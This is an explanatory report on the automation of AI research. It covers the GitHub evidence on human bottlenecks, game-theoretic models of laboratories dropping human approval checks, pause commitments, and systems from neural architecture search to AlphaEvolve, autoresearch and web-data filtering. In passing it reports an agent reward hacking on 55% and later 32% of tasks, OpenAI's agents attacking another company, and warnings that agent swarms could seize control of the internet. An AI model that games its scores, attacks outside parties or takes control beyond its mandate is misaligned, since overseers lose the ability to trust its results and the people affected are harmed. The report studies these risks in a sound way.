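If people remain the slow step, most of any gain in coding should be lost before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that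 work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the main measure of coding activity, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Based on the whole pattern, the estimated elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. An elasticity above 1 would mean that extra code could largely make up for a shortage of people to review and assemble it, but at 0.25 extra code is of little use unless people spend more time on that work.

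The model also limits how much extra code from one stage can raise the output of the next. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the limit is a factor of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its supply of code rises by 1%. With σ = 0.5, this is 1/(1 − θ), the same form as Amdahl's ceiling, so θ = 0.9 gives a limit of 10. With σ = 0.25 and the same θ, the limit is only about 2.2. The formula is probably too pessimistic because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed. In practice, developers can use some of the time they save on coding to review code.

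The model also implies that a given gain raises final output more when it comes at a later stage, because fewer human steps remain after it. This gives companies a reason to automate review even if the tools for it are less impressive than the tools for writing code.

Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains and did not measure how long people spent on each stage. The gains might instead shrink because developers put more changes into each release, or because agents write a lot of code that isn't worth releasing. The data on developers' output also cover only public repositories. A laboratory's research code mostly stays private and may never have a release, so the 30% figure can't be applied to AI research.

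### When a slow step saves compute

Amdahl's law includes the time people spend on a step but not what they achieve. If a researcher takes a day to reject a worthless experiment, her day counts as a delay in the formula, although she may have saved a week of computing.

Choosing which experiments to run matters more when ideas are plentiful and chips are scarce. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Once every chip is busy, approving experiments faster only makes the queue for chips longer, so progress depends on which experiments go first.

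At the $165 an hour assumed earlier for a researcher's time, an hour spent checking a $10,000 experiment is worth the money if one check in 60 prevents a wasted run. For a $100 experiment, the check costs more than the run. The calculation leaves out good ideas that the researcher wrongly rejects and chips that stand idle while she decides. Still, it suggests that a laboratory should let agents run cheap experiments freely and keep people in charge of expensive ones.

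How well this works depends on how good people's judgement is, and even skilled researchers sometimes choose badly, as the detours in Anthropic's test of research decisions show. The delay is also worthwhile only if people use their judgement, and the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company may have filtered out very little. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many proposed experiments its researchers turn down, or how many of those would have wasted compute.

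## Why do competing laboratories find it hard to hold back?

A laboratory that makes its agents wait for a researcher's approval has to consider what its rivals' agents are doing in the meantime. The argument that it cannot afford the wait has four premises:

1. A laboratory that takes people out of slow steps gets through the AI development cycle faster and so builds better models.
2. Better models attract customers and investors.
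3. Their money buys more compute, which improves the next models.
4. Rivals will take people out of these steps whatever one laboratory decides.

If all four are true, a laboratory that is alone in keeping its slow human steps falls further behind with every new model.

### A game for two laboratories

Suppose two equally good laboratories, A and B, each have a rule that a researcher must approve every change to the training process. If both keep this check or both drop it, they split the market and earn 6 each, in arbitrary units. If only one drops it, its models improve faster and it takes 3 from the other.

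Dropping the check also makes a serious accident more likely. Suppose each laboratory that drops it causes both laboratories to lose 2 on average, because the public and regulators may blame the whole industry for an accident. Anthropic describes this kind of shared harm in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that an incident involving any frontier AI could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses".

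| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A drops the check** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps the check, A gets 7 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 2 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the check whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

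Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on *g*, the business a laboratory wins by dropping the check alone, and *c*, the cost that each dropped check imposes on each laboratory. Dropping the check changes a laboratory's result by *g* − *c*, and if both drop it, each ends up 2*c* worse off than if both had kept it. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if 0 < *c* < *g*.

If *c* is greater than *g*, even a purely selfish laboratory keeps the check. If *c* is zero or negative, because automation does the laboratories no harm or even makes their research safer, both should drop the check and neither has a dilemma. The public might still be harmed, because the table includes only the effects on the two companies.

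In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic writes that it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. This suggests a different game from a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish laboratory would go ahead even if its rival stopped, because it would gain by doing so.

The promise makes more sense in an assurance game. Suppose the first laboratory to drop the check lowers both laboratories' payoffs by 4, and the second lowers them by only 1 more because the danger is already there. If both keep the check, each gets 6, while a laboratory that drops it alone gets 5, so each prefers to keep it as long as the other does. But if one drops it, the other gets −1 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it too. In this game, laboratories need only a reliable way to monitor each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties.

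An agreement to hold back would be difficult to check. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that the inputs to training have many other uses. Laboratories compete again with every new model, so each can respond if another breaks an agreement. But that threat stops being a deterrent if a company believes the next lead could be permanent. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, most researchers interviewed for an October report by Gladstone AI, including some from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) to emerge within three to twelve months.

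### The goals that laboratories have announced

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

In its S-1, Anthropic calls its goal of automating AI research "closing the loop". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as the company's core business plan and notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Such filings list almost anything that could go wrong, so the claim is weaker than a forecast, but the company is still telling investors that it sees automated research as part of the competition.

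Google's leaders' statements from October 2026 are harder to reconcile. Shortly after Brin's remark about the "RSI treadmill", Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Kantrowitz in an interview published as *Sundar Pichai* that the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". He described agents and researchers working together on parts of model development. Yet on the earnings call of 28 October he told investors to expect twelve months of "continued acceleration because of RSI", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. Both statements can be true if he means that partial automation already speeds up the work.

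Pichai also told Kantrowitz that one reason to stay in the race is that frontier models "will be better at developing the next set of models". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, called being at the frontier "priority zero" and credited self-improvement for the recent jump in Google's models. He added that people would keep overseeing the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

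Competitive pressure depends on what each company expects its rivals to gain, so it can build up long before anyone has shown that automated research speeds up progress. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's own safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research.

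### How much a lead is worth

Google's year shows how quickly a company can lose the lead and regain it. In July 2026, analysts from JPMorgan and Barclays questioned Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, about slow releases after the company delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had planned for June. He replied that Google would release Gemini 4 models almost monthly, according to NTV's Turkish news report *Google yapay zeka yarışında geriye mi düşüyor?* (2026). The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* reports that he also acknowledged Google needed a much larger base model to catch up with the leaders.

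A laboratory's lead may last only a few weeks, and people may not agree on who has it. By October, Argon was beating OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models on several kinds of benchmark, according to Kantrowitz. Two weeks after Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked as the most intelligent model so far. At about the same time, thezvi judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and Argon almost certainly no match for it.

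The lead among AI laboratories can change several times in three months, so a laboratory that paused for that long could lose ground. It might still catch up, as Google did when it spent the summer behind and was back among the leaders by the autumn.

Google had other income in the meantime. Its cloud revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, while analysts were worrying about its models, and by 103% in the third. Anthropic depends more directly on how good its models are. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Even so, thezvi considers the growth disappointing and links it to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models.

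Anthropic has also made spending commitments on the assumption that it will keep growing. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $67 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could leave the company short of cash, because customers pay for what they use while many of its costs are fixed.

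Anthropic's finances suggest, however, that it could afford to stop development for a few months as long as most of its customers stayed. At the end of June, it held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two to three years of those payments without any revenue. This leaves out salaries and other costs, and the payments may rise over time, but customers would also go on paying for existing models during a pause.

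Companies also need time to turn money into compute. Pichai says Google's compute today reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that the whole industry is short of compute, according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*. On that timescale, extra revenue from a better model this autumn would pay for chips that arrive in about two years. Until then, the main way a company can give its researchers more compute is to take it from something else. Google already does this, and Pichai says its cloud business gives up short-term revenue to free chips for frontier development.

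### What investors ask for

Investors do not always reward companies for racing. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 13% the day after Google's October earnings call, reducing its market value by roughly $500 billion, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's *כחצי טריליון דולר נמחקו משווי החברה* (2026). They fell even though Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had predicted faster progress. Alphabet had spent $51 billion on capital investment in three months, and its free cash flow was negative $9 billion.

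Disappointing revenue from search advertising probably mattered more. *Alphabet (Q3 Results)*, by the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, blames the fall in confidence mainly on search, although it also notes that keeping up at the frontier is becoming more expensive. Together with the questions in July, the fall suggests that shareholders want new models quickly but will not accept unlimited spending on them.

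Companies preparing to sell shares have a further reason to keep releasing models. Anthropic, which is seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, says in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

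OpenAI may make the opposite choice. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since signalled that it will not go ahead while safety risks are growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If he keeps to this, OpenAI will go without a large source of capital for at least a while, though it can still raise money privately.

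### Promises to pause

Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest sign that competition affects how far a laboratory will hold back. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

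Four months later, Anthropic explained the reasoning in an essay: "Whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". A pause by one laboratory would therefore mostly change who is in front. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, with agreed rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic asks for the world to have the option to pause, which is slightly more cautious than advocating a conditional pause, as Fortune (2026) described it.

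This reasoning may well be sincere, but it also suits a company that wants to keep going. If every laboratory will hold back only if the others do, each can publicly support a slowdown without having to start one. The S-1 repeats this condition. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

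Competition can also weaken safety work without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic's draft prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. In a sample week in July, safety received 6% of the company's R&D compute and 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. These figures don't show that Anthropic devotes too little compute to safety, because nobody knows what share would be enough.

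### The case for slowing down, and the case against

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Amodei warned that AI systems might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet in another six to twelve months, Boston 25 News reports.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar case that month. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wants the companies' own safety policies to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and public bodies. Such enforcement would reduce the payoff, as shown in the table, for a laboratory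 that drops a check alone.

Pachocki also expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress in general. A laboratory that cannot tell what its agents are doing may not dare to use them for valuable work, and customers may feel the same. Dropping human checks could then do a company more harm than good, and companies would slow down out of self-interest. Laboratories can evidently hold back without a treaty, at least when the danger is specific and their own product is the cause. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked another company, and in September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Pichai says Google took longer than usual over Argon because of its capabilities.

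Pichai told Kantrowitz that it was "reasonable to be worried". The remedies he described were monitoring that lets people intervene while a model is working, industry-wide standards and independent evaluators comparable to financial auditors. He also expects regulation to play a role. Someone who thinks fully automated AI research is still far away will also think there is more time to put such measures in place.

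The laboratories also argue that slowing down could be dangerous. Pachocki says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Defenders who paused while attackers carried on would face better and better weapons, but the argument is weaker against a pause that everyone joins, because the attackers' models would stop improving too. It therefore supports Anthropic's refusal to pause alone better than it supports racing at full speed.

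Automated research could also speed up safety work. In Anthropic's April project on whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, agents made more progress than two human researchers had, although the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. If agents turn out to be as good at safety research as at making models more capable, a laboratory that holds them back also delays safety work. But the same agents can do either kind of research, and a company under competitive pressure still has to decide how many to assign to safety research.

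## How far has the design of architectures and algorithms been automated?

Designing a neural network by hand is slow because there are many possible designs, and a researcher can't tell which are good without training them. If each layer of a 15-layer image-recognition network can have one of 64 settings, there are about 10²⁷ possible designs. The same problem applies to many of the algorithms used with the network, such as the rule that adjusts its weights.

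Small tests can also mislead her, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. A test of 100 chip-hours costs $200 at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. A final training run on 10,000 chips for three months costs about $43 million, so no laboratory can compare many candidates at full size.

### Neural architecture search

Google researchers made an influential attempt to automate these choices in 2016. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. Their method works in a loop:

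1. People define a search space, the list of choices the controller may make. For each layer, it could pick a filter height and width from four values each, and one of four numbers of filters, which gives the 64 settings above.
2. The controller makes one choice after another until it has described a whole network.
3. A program builds this network and trains it on 45,000 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset.
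4. The program scores the trained network on 5,000 images that it did not see in training.
5. The controller's own weights change so that it makes choices like those in high-scoring networks more often.

The update in the last step can't use the ordinary training method, because no formula links a choice such as "filter height 5" smoothly to accuracy. Zoph and Le instead estimated the direction in which to change the controller's weights θ from a batch of *m* networks:

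∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ (Rₖ − b) ∇ log P(network k)

Here *Rₖ* is the score of network *k*, *b* is a running average of recent scores, and *P* is the probability that the controller proposes that network. Training makes the controller more likely to propose a network that scores above the average and less likely to propose one that scores below it. The score was the accuracy cubed, which widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 95% become 0.73 and 0.86.

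The controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at once. After further tuning, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, against 3.74% for a comparable network that people had designed. Another hand-designed network in the comparison had a lower error rate than both, at 3.46%.

Matching human designers this way took a lot of computation. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018) report in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that the earlier search used 800 graphics chips (GPUs) for 28 days. That is 22,400 GPU-days, although the paper prints the figure as GPU-hours. They reduced the computation for their own search by looking only for a small building block, or cell, on CIFAR-10. They then stacked copies of it into a larger network for a harder dataset.

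Most of the remaining computation went into training each candidate from scratch, after which its weights were discarded. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this with ENAS, a system that treats every possible design as part of one large network. All designs that include a given operation, such as a particular filter in layer 4, share a single set of weights for it.

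ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. It trains the weights for one pass through the data, using designs that the controller samples. Then it freezes the weights and trains the controller on how well designs score with them. At the end, it samples several designs, scores each on one small batch of examples and trains only the highest-scoring one from scratch.

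| Search | Hardware | GPU-hours | Reported error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 537,600 | 3.65% |
| Zoph and colleagues | 500 GPUs for 4 days | 48,000 | 2.40% |
| Pham and colleagues | 1 GPU for under 16 hours | Under 16 | 2.89% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the GPUs were of different generations and the networks differed in size and training. Even so, weight sharing cut the computation needed by a factor of well over a thousand. It also made the scores less reliable, because weights shared across an enormous number of designs may not suit any one of them well.

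### Why random search did nearly as well

A simple test of a search method is to compare it with random search, which draws designs at random from the same search space and keeps the best one. Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran this test in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, stopping the training of weak candidates early. Their best random design had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the published figure for the search method ENAS. On a language task, random search and ENAS performed almost equally well. DARTS, a stronger method, still beat random search with about the same amount of computing.

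Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods. None came with all the code, settings and random seeds that another laboratory would need to reproduce the results exactly. Most reported only the best network from what was presumably a single search, so it was hard to tell a good method from a lucky run.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets and found that most produced designs barely better than an average one from their own search space. In one space, more than 200 random designs had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10.

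The random designs were good because people had filled the search spaces with good components. Zoph and colleagues chose 13 operations that were already common in successful networks, fixed the overall layout by hand and used the controller to arrange the operations within a cell. They found random search only slightly worse than their controller, and took this as a sign that the search space was well built. Researchers no longer designed individual networks, but they still had to choose what a network could contain, which takes much the same expertise.

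*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared weight-sharing search with random search on a series of larger and harder search spaces. It found that weight sharing had a substantial advantage on some large, realistic tasks.

But these methods could not find anything outside their search space. No combination of the filters and recurrent cells on Zoph and Le's list would have produced the Transformer, which appeared only a few months after their paper. The idea took little compute to test. According to Vaswani and colleagues' *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the larger version trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. That is 672 GPU-hours, one eight-hundredth of what Zoph and Le's search used, although on newer chips.

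### AlphaEvolve

Language models loosen this restriction, because they can edit almost any code and have read a great deal about how other people solved similar problems. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scorer, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers.
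2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with other earlier attempts, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit to the parent. A small, fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a larger one adds fewer but better suggestions.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the scorer. Candidates face easy tests first, and only those that do well go on to more expensive ones.
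5. Promising programs enter the database and can become parents in later rounds. The database deliberately keeps a variety of programs, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, in which the language model supplies the mutations and the scorer determines which survive. Zoph and Le's controller had to learn everything from its scores, whereas Gemini can propose sensible edits from the start. Bigger models helped a lot. FunSearch, an earlier Google system that used small models, needed millions of suggestions and changed at most about 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can change hundreds of lines.

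Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle can't take more jobs, so that spare capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve found this rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

In this formula, *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms penalise imbalance between *c* and *m*. A job that would use 20% of both gets a score of −2.4, while one that would use 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory gets −4.75.

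Engineers tested the rule in a simulator and on recent data not used in the search, then deployed it across Google. The company says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Engineers can also read the rule and see what it does, which was one reason Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same job.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a chip, by 23% on average. The kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and the speedup cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The labour saved may matter more, because Google says this kind of tuning used to take engineers several months and now takes days.

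Two other results needed more human checking. AlphaEvolve made one version of FlashAttention, a kernel for the Transformer's central operation, 32% faster. The system compared each edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers checked the change. Google's other design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

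All these figures come from Google and describe successful projects. The paper doesn't report how many others at the company failed.

### What came after AlphaEvolve

Outside groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. It also outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with the same budget. The basic method therefore doesn't depend on Google's models or code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists other systems, including EvoX from March 2026.

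Google now offers AlphaEvolve to outside customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, they have to supply working code and the measures for judging it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to a method for computing on encrypted data. There too, a programmer writes the instructions, the starting code and the scorer.

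Writing a good scorer can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) looks at experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research. They spent many months working out constraints they had not thought to state and rewards that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Often they noticed what was missing only when they saw the results. Researchers had put the same sort of work into search spaces a few years earlier.

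Some newer systems apply the search to the research agent itself. 虎嗅网 describes AIDE², a system from September 2026 in which an agent edits its own program, tests the new version on AI research tasks and keeps it only if it does well on a hidden evaluation. The improved agent then carries out the next round. In eight days without human help, the system found seven successive improvements to how the agent searches, remembers and manages information. On tasks not used in the search, the resulting agent matched or beat one that engineers had tuned by hand.

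On one group of these tasks, the agent's rate of reward hacking, or raising its score without doing the task properly, fell from 55% to 32%. An agent that cheats this often still needs careful scoring. These results come from a preprint. AIDE² improved the software around a language model and did not change the model's weights.

### Systems that propose whole architectures

AlphaEvolve's best-documented gains for AI training came from speeding up components whose function was already fixed. The more ambitious ASI-Arch, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), searches for new forms of linear attention, a family of replacements for the Transformer's attention mechanism. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in ordinary attention, but only doubles the work in linear attention.

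ASI-Arch divides the research among language models in three roles. A "researcher" proposes a design and writes the code, an "engineer" trains the model and fixes errors, and an "analyst" studies the results to inform the next round. The system also draws on a collection of ideas from published papers. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and, by the paper's count, found 106 architectures that beat the previous best. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing comes to $40,000, or less than $400 for each successful design.

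The title compares this with the victory of Google's Go program AlphaGo over a world champion, but the evidence falls far short of supporting that comparison. The experiments used small models, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and a frontier laboratory would want to see the gains hold in far larger ones. Some of the 1,773 candidates will also score well by luck, and the differences Li and Talwalkar observed between repeated runs are a reason for caution here too.

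The paper also claims to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful architectures rose steadily with computing. But a search with a constant success rate of one in 17 would produce the same straight line. To show that discovery improves with scale, ASI-Arch would need to find better architectures as it goes on, or find them at a rising rate.

### Autoresearch

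Karpathy released a much simpler system, autoresearch, in March 2026. It has one file of training code that an agent may edit, a file of instructions that a person writes, and a fixed program that prepares the data and measures the result. The agent changes the code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

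Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his own code for training small language models. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also helped on a model with twice as many layers, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms made training to GPT-2's level about 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5 times faster each year. At that rate, an 11% reduction in training time takes about six weeks, but the agent found one in two days. The two measures of GPT-2's level are not quite the same, though, and one good run on one person's code doesn't show that agents could keep up this pace.

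The changes mostly fixed errors and poor settings, such as a missing multiplier in the attention code and badly chosen values in the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Karpathy had missed these problems when he tuned the code by hand. The five-minute limit also favours changes that help early, so an architecture that learned slowly at first but ended up better would lose every comparison.

### Anthropic's training-code test

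Anthropic's training-code test, described earlier, is the best record of how quickly agents have improved at this sort of work. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, a 17-fold increase in eleven months on a task with a fixed goal and measure of success.

Google's experience with Gemini shows why Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speedup. Engineers had already optimised Gemini's training code, and a kernel that AlphaEvolve made 23% faster cut total training time by only 1%. AlphaEvolve used much weaker models than Mythos Preview, but a better model can't remove waste that engineers have already eliminated.

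A skilled person reaches about 4 times, compared with Claude's 52, but the person worked for a day at most, so the test doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a researcher. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long someone would need to reach 52 times, or say whether anyone could. The test does show that newer models are far better than older ones at the same task, which is how Anthropic recommends reading the result.

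Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will improve quickly at particular kinds of optimisation without getting equally good at every kind of algorithmic improvement. Scores on tests like this one could then keep rising while progress in AI slowed for lack of other ideas.

### How much the cost of checking explains

Agents can now do most of the work of speeding up kernels, tuning training settings and improving rules such as the ones Google uses to schedule jobs. This is about AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, because people still set the goal and approve the result. Agents can also invent and test variations on a known architecture, but only in small models. The evidence here does not show agents choosing the architecture of a frontier model, let alone inventing a successor to the Transformer.

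The cost of checking explains much of this pattern, as it does for AI research in general. Testing a small architecture takes minutes or hours of training, and AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. At $2 an hour, a thousand tests of that size cost $200,000. A thousand tests at the scale of the final run above would cost $43 billion, so somebody has to judge from small experiments which design is worth the money.

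In a study called RSI Tax, cited by 虎嗅网, verification made up 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement, even though agents did all of it. One way to reduce this cost is to run fewer tests. A coding agent called ELITE, from November 2026, reads the code of several variants of itself and merges the changes that seem compatible, without first testing each variant on full tasks. It raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that did test their variants scored 86.7% and 88.3%, but took about nine and three times as long, respectively.

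But lowering the cost of testing would not be enough to automate the rest. The Transformer cost little to test in 2017, but it was hard to think of. Language models can at least write down an idea of that kind, which Zoph and Le's controller could not. Yet autoresearch mostly found repairs, and ASI-Arch stayed within a family of designs that people had already chosen. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents also found the easy gains and then ran out of ideas sooner than people did.

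A fast scorer also doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve had automatic scoring but still took months to work out what to ask for. A laboratory that wants a better architecture has to decide how much weight to give speed, memory use, accuracy and reliability, and which small test predicts all four in a model thousands of times larger. Agents can help with these decisions, but in the systems described here people still make them.

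## How has data work moved from people to models?

A laboratory can also improve a model by giving it better training data. Preparing this data involves four jobs: choosing text for pre-training, writing example answers for the model to imitate, judging the model's own answers, and building tasks for it to practise on in reinforcement learning. Models have taken over much of the first three jobs, but the fourth has helped create a fast-growing market for the work of lawyers, doctors and other specialists.

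### Choosing text for pre-training

Nobody could read a modern training corpus. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, contains 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, reading it once would take more than 350,000 people a working year.

People therefore wrote rules for a program to apply. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), researchers building FineWeb compared over 50 statistics in better and worse collections of pages, derived 16 possible rules and trained small models to test them. They kept three of the rules, one of which removes pages on which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation. Rules like this catch menus and broken text, but they don't measure whether a page explains anything well.

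For a subset called FineWeb-Edu, the same researchers had a language model judge quality:

1. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to add up points criterion by criterion and to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
2. The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores. It turns a page into a list of numbers that represent its content, then calculates a score from them.
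3. They used the other 50,000 pages to check how well the classifier reproduced Llama's scores.
4. The classifier scored every page in FineWeb, and the researchers kept those with at least 3 points.

The last step took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost $12,000 at the $2 an hour used earlier. It kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. A small model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on the unfiltered text. On ARC, a set of science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

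The classifier had an F1 score, which penalises both wrong selections and missed pages, of 82%. But the researchers treated Llama's scores as the truth, so this measures how well the classifier agrees with Llama, not with a person. People also chose the cut-off. A minimum score of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The filter also raised the share of text on education and history and lowered the share on business, entertainment and travel.

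A laboratory can skip the scoring and give the classifier ready-made examples of good and bad text. For the filter in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the good examples were model-written answers to instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and the bad examples were random web pages. Most of the experiments with this type of classifier were about which examples to use.

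That choice can have side effects. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the classifier's mistakes and suggested that it learned to mark down news articles because they are not written as questions and answers. *Gaperon* (2025) found that the classifier ranks every question from MMLU and GSM8k, a mathematics test, among the top 5% of documents. If the web data contains copies of these questions, keeping only the top 5% makes them about 20 times as common. Some of the improvement in test scores after filtering may then come from the model having seen the questions.

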